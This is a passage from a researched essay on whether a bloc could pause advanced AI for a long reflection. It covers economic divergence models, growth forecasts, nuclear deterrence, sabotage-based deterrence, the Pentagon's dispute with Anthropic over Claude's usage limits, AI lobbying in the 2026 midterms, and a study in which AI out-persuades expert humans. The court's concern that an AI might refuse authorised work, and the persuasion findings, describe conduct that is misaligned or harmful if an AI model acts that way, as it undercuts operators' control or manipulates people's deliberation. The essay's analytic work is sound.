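Here p and q are the rates at which each gap would close by itself, β is how strongly use improves AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI increases use. If p and q are both positive, the gaps close when pq is greater than βρ and widen when pq is smaller. If better AI speeds up further AI progress enough to outweigh copying, p is negative and the gaps always widen.

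One of Sytsma's illustrative cases has p = q = 0.15, β = 0.2 and ρ = 0.4. With plentiful hardware, the leader pulls away because βρ (0.08) is greater than pq (0.0225). When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as it can run, and the gaps widen if βμ is greater than p(r − μ). Here μ is how strongly an income lead feeds into hardware, and r is the rate at which the hardware gap would close by itself. If μ = 0.05 and r = 0.15, the follower catches up, because βμ is 0.01 and p(r − μ) is 0.015. If μ doubles, they become 0.02 and 0.0075, and the leader pulls away again. A chip shortage can therefore protect a follower from a leader that invests modestly in hardware, but not from one that invests much more of its income.

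Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values picked at random. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. The shortest and longest head starts gave these results after 20 years:

| Head start and capital adjustment | Converging | Diverging, below 100-fold | 100-fold income gap reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
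| 3 months, fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 24 months, slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months, fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Across all eight combinations, between 39% and 62% of runs reached a 100-fold gap, and between 20% and 24% converged. A similar gap, 105-fold, opens when one economy grows 30% a year and another grows 3% a year for 20 years. In the diverging runs that stayed below 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start widened the final gap but hardly changed how many runs converged.

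These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma made the ranges wide to explore what could happen and gave every value in a range the same chance of being picked. The most important range, for the effect of a quality gap on its own growth, runs from −0.30, where the gap closes quickly, to 0.50, where it strongly reinforces itself. About five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about five-eighths of the runs were bound to diverge whatever the other values were. These runs include 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 82, 80 got there by reinvesting income in hardware and 2 through learning from use.

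The upper limit of 0.50 rests on further guesses. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards quality, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after rivals have copied what they can. If the leader kept only a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.10. Only a quarter of the runs would then be self-reinforcing, and the share that converged would roughly double, to between 40% and 47%. The headline result therefore depends heavily on diffusion, which Davidson was unsure about. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the conditions for self-sustaining acceleration among the things economists still have to estimate.

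Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that it obeys its operators, and that catching up gets no easier as the gap grows. He notes that if catching up did get easier, a gap that would otherwise widen forever would settle at some very large size. The model probably understates how far an abstainer would fall behind, because its follower is trying to compete and the leader's head start lasts at most two years. A fifty-year reflection would give a deployer a head start 25 times as long.

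### How soon would a follower have to act?

For the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, Sytsma tested whether the follower could have prevented it by acting when the leader was five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial," restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its building of hardware. The other, "ecosystem containment," uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's products out of other markets.

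When AI progress reinforced itself, strong denial prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5% of runs and delayed it by an average of 1.3 years in the rest. Containment prevented the gap in less than 1% of runs. Leads that came from learning and reinvestment were much easier to prevent. Strong denial prevented 93% of them, weak denial 30%, and strong containment 19%.

Acting earlier helps most where AI progress reinforces itself. In that case, strong denial at an early stage prevents about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps, and that share falls quickly with delay. Sytsma concludes that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. This conclusion is less convincing for the slower kind of lead, where strong denial works about equally well at any of the earlier stages.

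If the leader grows 30% a year and the abstainer 3%, the fivefold gap arrives in just under seven years. A bloc that had agreed to deliberate for fifty years would have to decide well before then whether to start an economic war with its partner. It would also need to control something the leader could not do without, such as ASML's machines today, and every year of waiting would give the leader more time to find a substitute. Sytsma advises governments to prepare for rapid response "rather than deliberative optimization". That may be good advice for a follower, but it would force the abstainer to cut its reflection short.

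### Why many economists expect much less

Most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) explains why using weak links, which are steps in production that machines cannot yet do and that hold back the rest. He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, despite the inventions made in that period. Jones thinks it distinctly possible that AI will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to slow the change.

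If a job takes 100 hours and 2 of them are spent on programming, a machine that programs instantly raises output by only about 2%. A machine that does 90 hours of the work instantly raises output tenfold, and one that does 99 raises it 100-fold. The large gains come only after machines have taken over nearly all the work, and then they come quickly. An abstainer might therefore see its rival gain little for many years, and have very little time to respond when that changed.

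*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the American economy, with preliminary figures. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) quotes two of the model's results, that output would be 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion in growth might become detectable some time after 2100. In the model's fastest scenario, growth rises to 13% by 2040, according to *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because automation may come earlier than Jones allows.

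*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses experiments to estimate the gains. People doing consulting, data analysis and management tasks finished them about 8% faster with each year of progress in AI models. Acemoglu's method then gives an estimated gain of about 20% for the whole economy over ten years. The calculation keeps the mix of tasks in the economy fixed and leaves out any help that AI gives to research, the feedback that Davidson and Sytsma care about most.

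A large survey also found modest expectations. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 forecasters with a record of high accuracy and 401 members of the public (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median forecast in each group was growth of 2.5% a year. The economists gave a 14% chance of exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, which has the same title.

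When the survey asked people to suppose that this rapid progress had happened, they forecast growth of only 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025, according to the researchers' summary in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). They are therefore cautious about how much very capable AI would do for an economy, as well as about when it will arrive. But in the rapid scenario AI surpasses people at many tasks, while Sytsma assumes that it can do all of them. If weak links hold growth back, that difference could have an enormous effect on growth.

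### What the figures show so far

Measured productivity looks much closer to the economists' forecasts than to 30% growth. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The 3.6% in the headline is one quarter's growth, annualized, and single quarters can mislead. A year earlier, the annualized figure was 4.9%, while growth over the full year was 1.9%, according to The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026).

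US productivity has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, up from 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. AI may explain part of the increase, but the period starts three years before ChatGPT appeared. Growth also slowed from 3.2% in 2024 to 2.3% in 2025, while AI was improving, according to revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet.

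Goldman Sachs found the pickup in productivity concentrated in technology, research, engineering and consulting, where AI is especially useful, but thought it too early to give AI all the credit. Mint's *Behind job weakness are hints of a productivity revival* (October 2025) reports this finding. It also cites a Gallup survey in which 19% of employees used AI at least a few times a week, and a study of 52 organisations, 95% of which had seen no return from their AI projects. Both figures are from 2025, and use may well have grown since.

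Investment was also small by the standards of the RAND model. Companies spent about $103 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025. At that rate, a full year's spending would be about 0.4% of world output. Sytsma considers investment ranging from 0.3% to 10% of world output, and compares the 10% level to wartime mobilisation.

None of this refutes the forecasts of explosive growth, because nobody yet has AI that can do every job. If Jones is right that the large gains come last, we should expect slow growth now whether or not explosive growth follows. Sytsma would watch how fast deployment spreads, how much income goes into hardware and how much AI improves through use. Those figures might give an abstainer some warning before its rival's output surged.

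### Would the lead last?

How long a bloc could wait without falling too far behind depends on which forecast is right. The table shows how much larger a deployer's economy would become if each difference in growth continued.

| Deployer's growth against abstainer's | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 50 years | Years until a fivefold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% against 3% | 10 | 114,000 | 7 |
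| 13% against 3% | 2.5 | 103 | 17 |
| 3.5% against 2.4% | 1.1 | 1.7 | 151 |
| 2.2% against 1.5% | 1.07 | 1.4 | 234 |

The last row attributes all of the improvement in American productivity since 2019 to AI. If the economists are right, the abstainer would still have more than half the deployer's output after fifty years of deliberation. But Ord would ideally allow thousands of years, and after 1,000 years, growth of 3.5% against 2.4% produces a gap of about 44,000-fold. No economy could grow at either rate for that long without reaching physical limits, but the gap would be ruinous long before then.

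An abstainer that later deployed AI might catch up, because countries that were behind have done so before. By 2022 South Korea and Japan had reached about 90% of American income per person, according to a chart that Davidson reproduces. This took decades, and they did it largely by adopting technology that others had developed. A late deployer could do the same only if the leader let its technology spread, and a leader that had worked hard to get ahead might refuse.

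Even then, the lead might not last. Davidson expects technology to reach its ultimate limits eventually, after which the leader stops growing and the others catch up. He thinks a leader could prevent this by claiming the solar system's resources while still ahead.

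## Would military advantage force a decision before the reflection was finished?

An abstainer that accepted being poorer than its rival would still have to consider what the rival could do with its wealth. The worst case is that the rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, concerns the holder's capabilities, not its intentions, so a bloc might have such an advantage without planning to attack anyone.

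The abstainer would have good reason to fear such a bloc anyway. Over a fifty-year reflection, the abstainer would depend on the restraint of future ministers who are now children. A friendly government could lose an election, or learn during a tariff dispute that it can get its way by hinting at force.

The size of the lead also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that AI at capability level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 without giving it much power over one only slightly behind. This is reassuring for a close runner-up, but an actor that abstains from the race can't rely on it, because it falls further behind the leader every year.

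Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. In *Situational Awareness*, he compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with military technology 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000, although the coalition had no real advantage in numbers. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. The Gulf War shows how much a technological lead helps in conventional fighting, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the two states most likely to race have many.

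### Why the rising side's promises may not help

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight. War destroys lives and wealth, so there is usually some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A rising state can promise today to respect a settlement, but once it is stronger it will gain by demanding more, and no court can hold it to its word. A declining state that foresees this may start a preventive war while it still has a fair chance of winning, even if neither side wants to fight.

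Suppose two blocs agree to reflect for fifty years and to split 100 points a year equally in the meantime. One of them then starts using AI in its arms industry, and its new weapons will be ready in year ten. Until then, each bloc would have an even chance of winning a war. Afterwards, the bloc without them would have only a 10% chance. The winner of a war in year ten gets all 4,000 points from the remaining forty years, and each side loses 500 points by fighting.

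| The abstainer's choice in year ten | What it can expect over the next forty years |
|---|---|
| Attack just before the weapons are ready | 0.5 × 4,000 − 500 = 1,500 |
| Wait, then fight | 0.1 × 4,000 − 500 = −100 |
| Wait, then accept whatever the rival offers | As little as 0 |
| Wait, if equal shares were certain | 2,000 |

Both blocs would prefer equal shares to war, since the rising bloc also expects only 1,500 from fighting in year ten. But once the rising bloc's weapons are ready, it can demand everything, because the abstainer would be better off accepting nothing than fighting. The abstainer expects this, so it attacks first. Larger payments to the abstainer during the first ten years wouldn't help, because the abstainer could take the money and attack anyway.

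The abstainer would do better by waiting if the rising bloc could credibly commit to leaving it slightly more than 37.5 points a year after year ten. The rising bloc would still keep nearly 2,500 points over the forty years, far more than it could expect from the war. But an ordinary promise wouldn't be enough, because the rising bloc could withdraw it after becoming stronger.

The result also depends on how far ahead the abstainer's ministers look. If they care about nothing after year twenty, an attack is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 500, or zero, which is no better than giving in. Each additional year they care about adds 50 points to the value of attacking. Governments that look further ahead are probably more likely to want a long reflection, but in this example they also have a stronger motive for preventive war.

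Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces several kinds of conflict to large, rapid shifts in power. Speed matters because the rising side can compensate the declining side for a slow shift as it happens. Suppose the abstainer's chance of winning falls by one percentage point a year, starting now. The rising bloc could keep the peace by handing over 99% of the first year's income, 97% of the second year's, and so on. But no single year's income could make up for a sudden fall in the abstainer's chance of winning from 50% to 10%. A burst of AI progress is therefore more dangerous than the same progress spread over decades.

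If each side lost 2,000 points in the war instead of 500, an attack in year ten would gain the abstainer nothing on average. Nuclear weapons could easily make war that destructive, provided neither side can destroy the other's weapons first.

### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Nuclear deterrence rests on the second strike, a state's ability to destroy some of its attacker's cities even after the heaviest attack. Aschenbrenner thinks a couple of years' lead in superintelligence would remove that ability. Better sensors could locate the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers on land. Millions of mouse-sized drones could slip across the border and sabotage nuclear forces. Robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and superhuman hacking might shut down an army before it fired.

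Fearon (2025), in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that countermeasures would defeat efforts to disarm a nuclear-armed opponent, and that even a state without advanced AI could use many of them. The attacker must destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and the attacker can't rehearse them against the real target.

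An attacker can be very likely to destroy each target and still fail to destroy them all. Suppose it must hit 200 targets and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. It destroys all of them only 13% of the time. At 99.9% per target, it succeeds 82% of the time, which still leaves almost a one-in-five chance that something survives to hit back. The defender can also add decoys or move its weapons. Fearon reports a suggestion that if AI made the oceans transparent, the United States, Russia and China could put their missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

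He thinks perfect missile defence is even less likely. Missiles that change course unpredictably are very hard to track, and cheap decoys add many more objects to track. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't stop a bomb smuggled in with drugs or carried by an underwater drone released near a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

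States already keep much of their nuclear command equipment off outside networks to protect it from cyberattack, and they could do this more rigorously. Fearon suggests protecting messages that must travel by radio with strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes. He expects the damage from a cyberattack to be temporary, so the attacker would then have to use bombs or overthrow the government. As a last resort, crews could program missiles before launch so that the missiles needed no further contact, though he admits this would be dangerous.

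Fearon's most convincing argument is that a leader considering a first strike would want near certainty, which AI can't provide for an operation that nobody can test. He is less convincing about an opponent that falls further behind for decades. For conventional forces, he says the defender would benefit from time to adjust or from having the same AI as the attacker. A state that abstained from advanced AI would have time at first, but it would need to keep finding defenses against weapons designed by AI far cleverer than its own engineers. If it used advanced AI for that work, its rival would have to take its word that the purpose was defensive.

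Rendall and colleagues add that a threat can be hard to imagine and still be likely. They suggest that people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Some of Fearon's limits would apply to any intelligence, since no computer can predict which way a general will attack if he decides by a private coin toss. But his doubts about sensors and interceptors concern engineering, where superintelligence would presumably be strongest.

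Specialists still disagree about how large a military advantage AI could give. Fearon cites a 2023 book by Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough to find every weapon may be beyond any computer. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, expects real military advantages but thinks they are easy to overstate. By contrast, Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* allows for a "wonder weapon" that disables an enemy's command systems and overwhelms its defences. OpenAI's own paper on the subject, *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), draws on interviews with senior national security leaders. All of this is informed judgement, and if Fearon is right, nobody could run the experiment that would settle the question.

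A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that the winner of the race will not rule the world if AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, and that everyone will be in danger, whoever wins, if AI disrupts it. Even if AI leaves deterrence intact, a government might end the reflection out of fear of a capability that its rival does not have. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival can find one's weapons would undermine deterrence and move nuclear powers closer to hair-trigger alert.

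Where deterrence holds, it strongly protects a country that stays out of the race. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon infers that even massive growth from AI would not let a country conquer a nuclear-armed opponent, so the hundredfold income gaps in RAND's model need not end in conquest. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more can beat the stronger one.

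A country that stayed out of the race would accept a high risk of nuclear war to defend its capital city, but probably not to enforce an agreement to leave distant stars alone. Nuclear weapons might therefore protect the people deliberating but fail to stop a rival from claiming the stars they are deliberating about. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and would need a nuclear-armed ally to take that risk for them.

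### Aschenbrenner's democratic lead

Aschenbrenner wants the United States and its democratic allies to reach superintelligence first, with a lead of perhaps two years, part of which they could use for safety work. He considers a safety treaty fanciful because countries would have too much to gain by cheating. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would have gained either side little. A country that secretly started a crash AI programme could gain far more if a few months' lead is decisive.

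Aschenbrenner proposes that the democracies offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the democracies will win. The democracies would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and guarantee not to interfere in the adversaries' affairs. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

He has some sympathy with the purpose of a long reflection. He says he believes in freedom and democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and he trusts experimenting and correcting errors. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent.

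Aschenbrenner's deal still depends on the kind of promise Fearon questioned in 1995. An America able to defeat anyone would be promising never to interfere with a much weaker China. China's strongest motive to attack would come shortly before the offer, when it knew it was losing but could still do serious damage. Aschenbrenner expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes and hopes the offer would help avoid a last-ditch attack. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could also empower a dictator in America.

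If rivals keep working, a two-year lead gives the democracies at most two years to deliberate. Deliberating for decades would require them to stop everyone else from catching up. If they managed that, no outsider could hurry them, and the first condition for insulation might hold better than it would under any balance of power. But the democracies would also control who deliberated and for how long. A Chinese-led coalition in the same position would probably reach different conclusions, so the plan fails the second condition.

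### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes to stop any state from gaining dominance through AI. It is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects its rivals to sabotage the project. They might begin with covert cyberattacks on the computers that train the system, and could eventually bomb the data centres.

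Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the great powers are already in roughly this position. To make it more stable, they propose that states build data centres far from cities and spell out how a confrontation might escalate.

Critics doubt that the threat is believable. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney titled their 2025 reply *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*. Rendall and colleagues think it unclear whether cyberattacks would work. They also find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion, in which each system builds a better one.

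Sabotage also needs a clear trigger. Miles Brundage, whose paper appears in the same collection as Fearon's, doubts that outside observers could tell from visible signs alone whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. He would reserve the threat of force for extreme breaches of safety and security standards that states had defined beforehand. This would make an attack easier to predict, but it might not help an abstainer, because a rival could put a perfectly obedient superintelligence in charge of its army without breaking a safety standard.

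In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that the actual pace of AI matters less than what leaders believe about it. Leaders will start a preventive war only if they fear what a rival is about to gain and think force is a good way to stop it. Rendall and colleagues note that officials' disbelief in superintelligence makes such a war less likely, but this protection would probably disappear once alignment was solved.

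Sabotage suits a long reflection better than a democratic lead does, because it restrains every bloc and leaves none in charge. But it would have to work for a very long time. If the scheme had a 1% chance of breaking down into war each year, the chance of at least one breakdown in fifty years would be about 40%. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware, which would make sabotage harder by replacing a few enormous targets with many small ones.

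The scheme also punishes only a bid for dominance and does not address ordinary growth. A bloc could still deploy AI in its factories and army a little more each year, and its rival would have to decide which year's increase justified a war. Sabotage could plausibly give people several years to arrange something better, but I would not expect it to last for the decades a reflection might need.

### What governments are doing now

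The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance", according to Rendall and colleagues, but it has also allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange in an all-out race. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as being on the horizon, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. An army can want AI for drones and targeting without wanting superintelligence, so these statements don't show that China is racing to build it.

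The two countries agreed on one limit in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would respect such a limit and cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. They think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and a country that abstains could end up in that position.

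In 2026, the US defence department came into open conflict with Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. By Anthropic's account, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 and in September insisted on having it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

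Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the later events, based on a court opinion. In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept the terms, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and the department then ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

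Anthropic challenged the department in two courts because Hegseth had acted under two laws. In August, a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second sabotage by "any person". The department therefore did not have to show hostile intent under the second law.

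Anthropic asked for a rehearing of the case on 13 October. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* on 18 November that the administration opposed the request. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Anthropic's products.

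The appeals court's reasoning matters for any plan that relies on developers to restrain military AI. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security work that the department considered authorised and necessary. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but held that the legal outcome depends on what the company does. The department wanted a system that would carry out any lawful order. Solving intent alignment would make such a system easier to build, and a developer that added its own limits could lose the department as a customer.

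The dispute was over two uses of AI, and Anthropic was willing to let the military use Claude for nearly everything else. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about how a government would treat a company that refused to race at all. But it does show how little one company's refusal can achieve, since Anthropic couldn't stop the department from buying from any competitor that accepted the terms.

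## Could those who gain early steer the reflection or end it?

Even if no bloc attacks another, the blocs still have to agree on how the stronger will treat the weaker, and that is easiest before they know which is which. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of two parties, Alice and Bob. At first, neither knows who will end up more influential, so both would gladly promise to treat the other with respect. But they talk at the slow pace most comfortable to them while competing as fast as they can. By the time they are ready to agree, one of them is far stronger and has no selfish reason to promise anything.

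*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in under ten years, while people went on thinking and talking at their usual pace. It compares this to living through the changes of the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. During a ten-year treaty negotiation, the world could change as much as it did between 1925 and 2025.

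### Bargaining before anyone has won

Suppose Alice and Bob are competing for 100 units of resources, and the winner takes everything unless they agree otherwise. Each values a share at the square root of its size, so the first units matter more than the last. All 100 units are worth 10 to either of them, and 50 units are worth about 7.1. If each has an even chance of winning, competing is worth 5 on average, so both prefer an equal split.

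The terms Alice and Bob will accept change as they learn more about who is likely to win. If Alice's chance of winning is q, she will accept no less than 100q² units, and Bob will accept no less than 100(1 − q)². The last column shows the result if each gets that minimum and they split the rest equally.

| Alice's chance of winning | Least she accepts | Least he accepts | Likely deal (Alice, Bob) |
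|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50, 50 |
| 70% | 49 | 9 | 70, 30 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 90, 10 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 100, 0 |

Alice stops accepting an equal split once her chance of winning passes 71%. She and Bob can still make a deal after that, but each gets a share equal to their chance of winning. Such a deal violates the second condition for insulation, because the shares would be reversed if Alice and Bob traded places.

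The example assumes that both are risk-averse. Someone who valued the hundredth unit as much as the first would be as happy with a 50% chance of all the resources as with half of them, so they would gain nothing by signing early.

Christiano suggests two remedies, which he calls "pretty weird". In the first, Alice and Bob quickly make a minimal agreement to isolate themselves from news of the outcome until they have reached a better agreement. Somebody else then has to compete for them and keep them both safe without revealing who is winning. Everyone with power over the terms also has to stay ignorant of this. A few dozen delegates could perhaps live without news for a year, but a government can hardly avoid knowing the size of its own economy. If it learnt that it was winning, it could replace its delegates.

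In the second remedy, the two sides wait until long after the competition is over, then allocate resources according to a very accurate prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing the result. Nobody has to stay ignorant or hurry. But the loser has to trust a prediction about a negotiation that never happened, probably made on computers the winner owns. Someone must also record what both sides wanted before the contest changed them. And the two sides must settle how long the imagined talks last and what the negotiators know, because different choices could produce different bargains.

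Both remedies depend on the winner keeping a promise made before winning, which is Fearon's commitment problem again. Intent alignment doesn't solve it, because an obedient system would help its operator get out of an old promise. Alice and Bob would need systems that carried out the agreement even if later ordered not to, and each would need to be able to inspect the other's system. If they can't arrange that, they will deliberate knowing who is ahead, and the leader will have several ways to influence the result.

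### What money bought in the 2026 elections

The American midterm elections of November 2026 are a first test of whether AI wealth can buy political influence. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections independently of candidates, fought over AI policy. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that the industry argues fifty sets of state rules would slow development and help China.

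The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

Reported spending totals differ. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Leading the Future's spending at $54 million or more and Public First's, by that group's own figures, at over $63 million. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and *Public First* use federal filings and give lower totals up to late October, of $37.3 million across 50 races for Leading the Future and $23.3 million across 14 races for Public First.

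According to NDTV Profit, 41 of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, compared with 10 of the 17 backed by Public First. Many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats, which makes its record less impressive. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by the end of October.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores but still got a nominee who had made similar promises.

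In South Carolina, committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and then backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed.

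The spending also provoked resistance. Public First's parent group raised $20 million in ten days at the end of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against the industry's money, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Brockman abandoned a second donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested. By October, Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

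Election results may miss some of the effect, because nobody can count the politicians who decided to keep quiet. Molly White, the writer who runs Citation Needed, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that a major aim was to send a message to other candidates considering a position on AI regulation.

Blocking a law in Congress is also much easier than passing one, as NDTV Profit points out. Insulating the reflection would require new laws, such as limits on deployment, so a company that gained from their absence would only have to keep enough allies in Congress to block them, and may not need to persuade the public.

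Public attention probably limited what money could do in 2026. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Most of the AI groups' ads did not discuss AI, according to researchers cited by Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Voters might pay far less attention to a commission on the ownership of asteroids, which would give a well-funded lobby more room to influence it.

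The industry's budget could also grow. If the two networks' combined $117 million increased by 30% a year, it would reach about $22 billion in twenty years. More money does not guarantee better results, though. Elon Musk spent roughly $224 million on Republicans in Texas in 2026, and Democrats won nearly every statewide race.

### Can AI out-argue the people deliberating?

A rich party could also try to change people's minds directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared each effect with the effect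 of a non-political chat with an AI.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 16 hours of research, 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

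The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics themselves. The coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Even then, no human in the first two studies had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

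The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. An assembly could impose a similar limit on anyone who addressed its members. But a limited AI would still argue as well as a coached champion, and its owner could run millions of copies.

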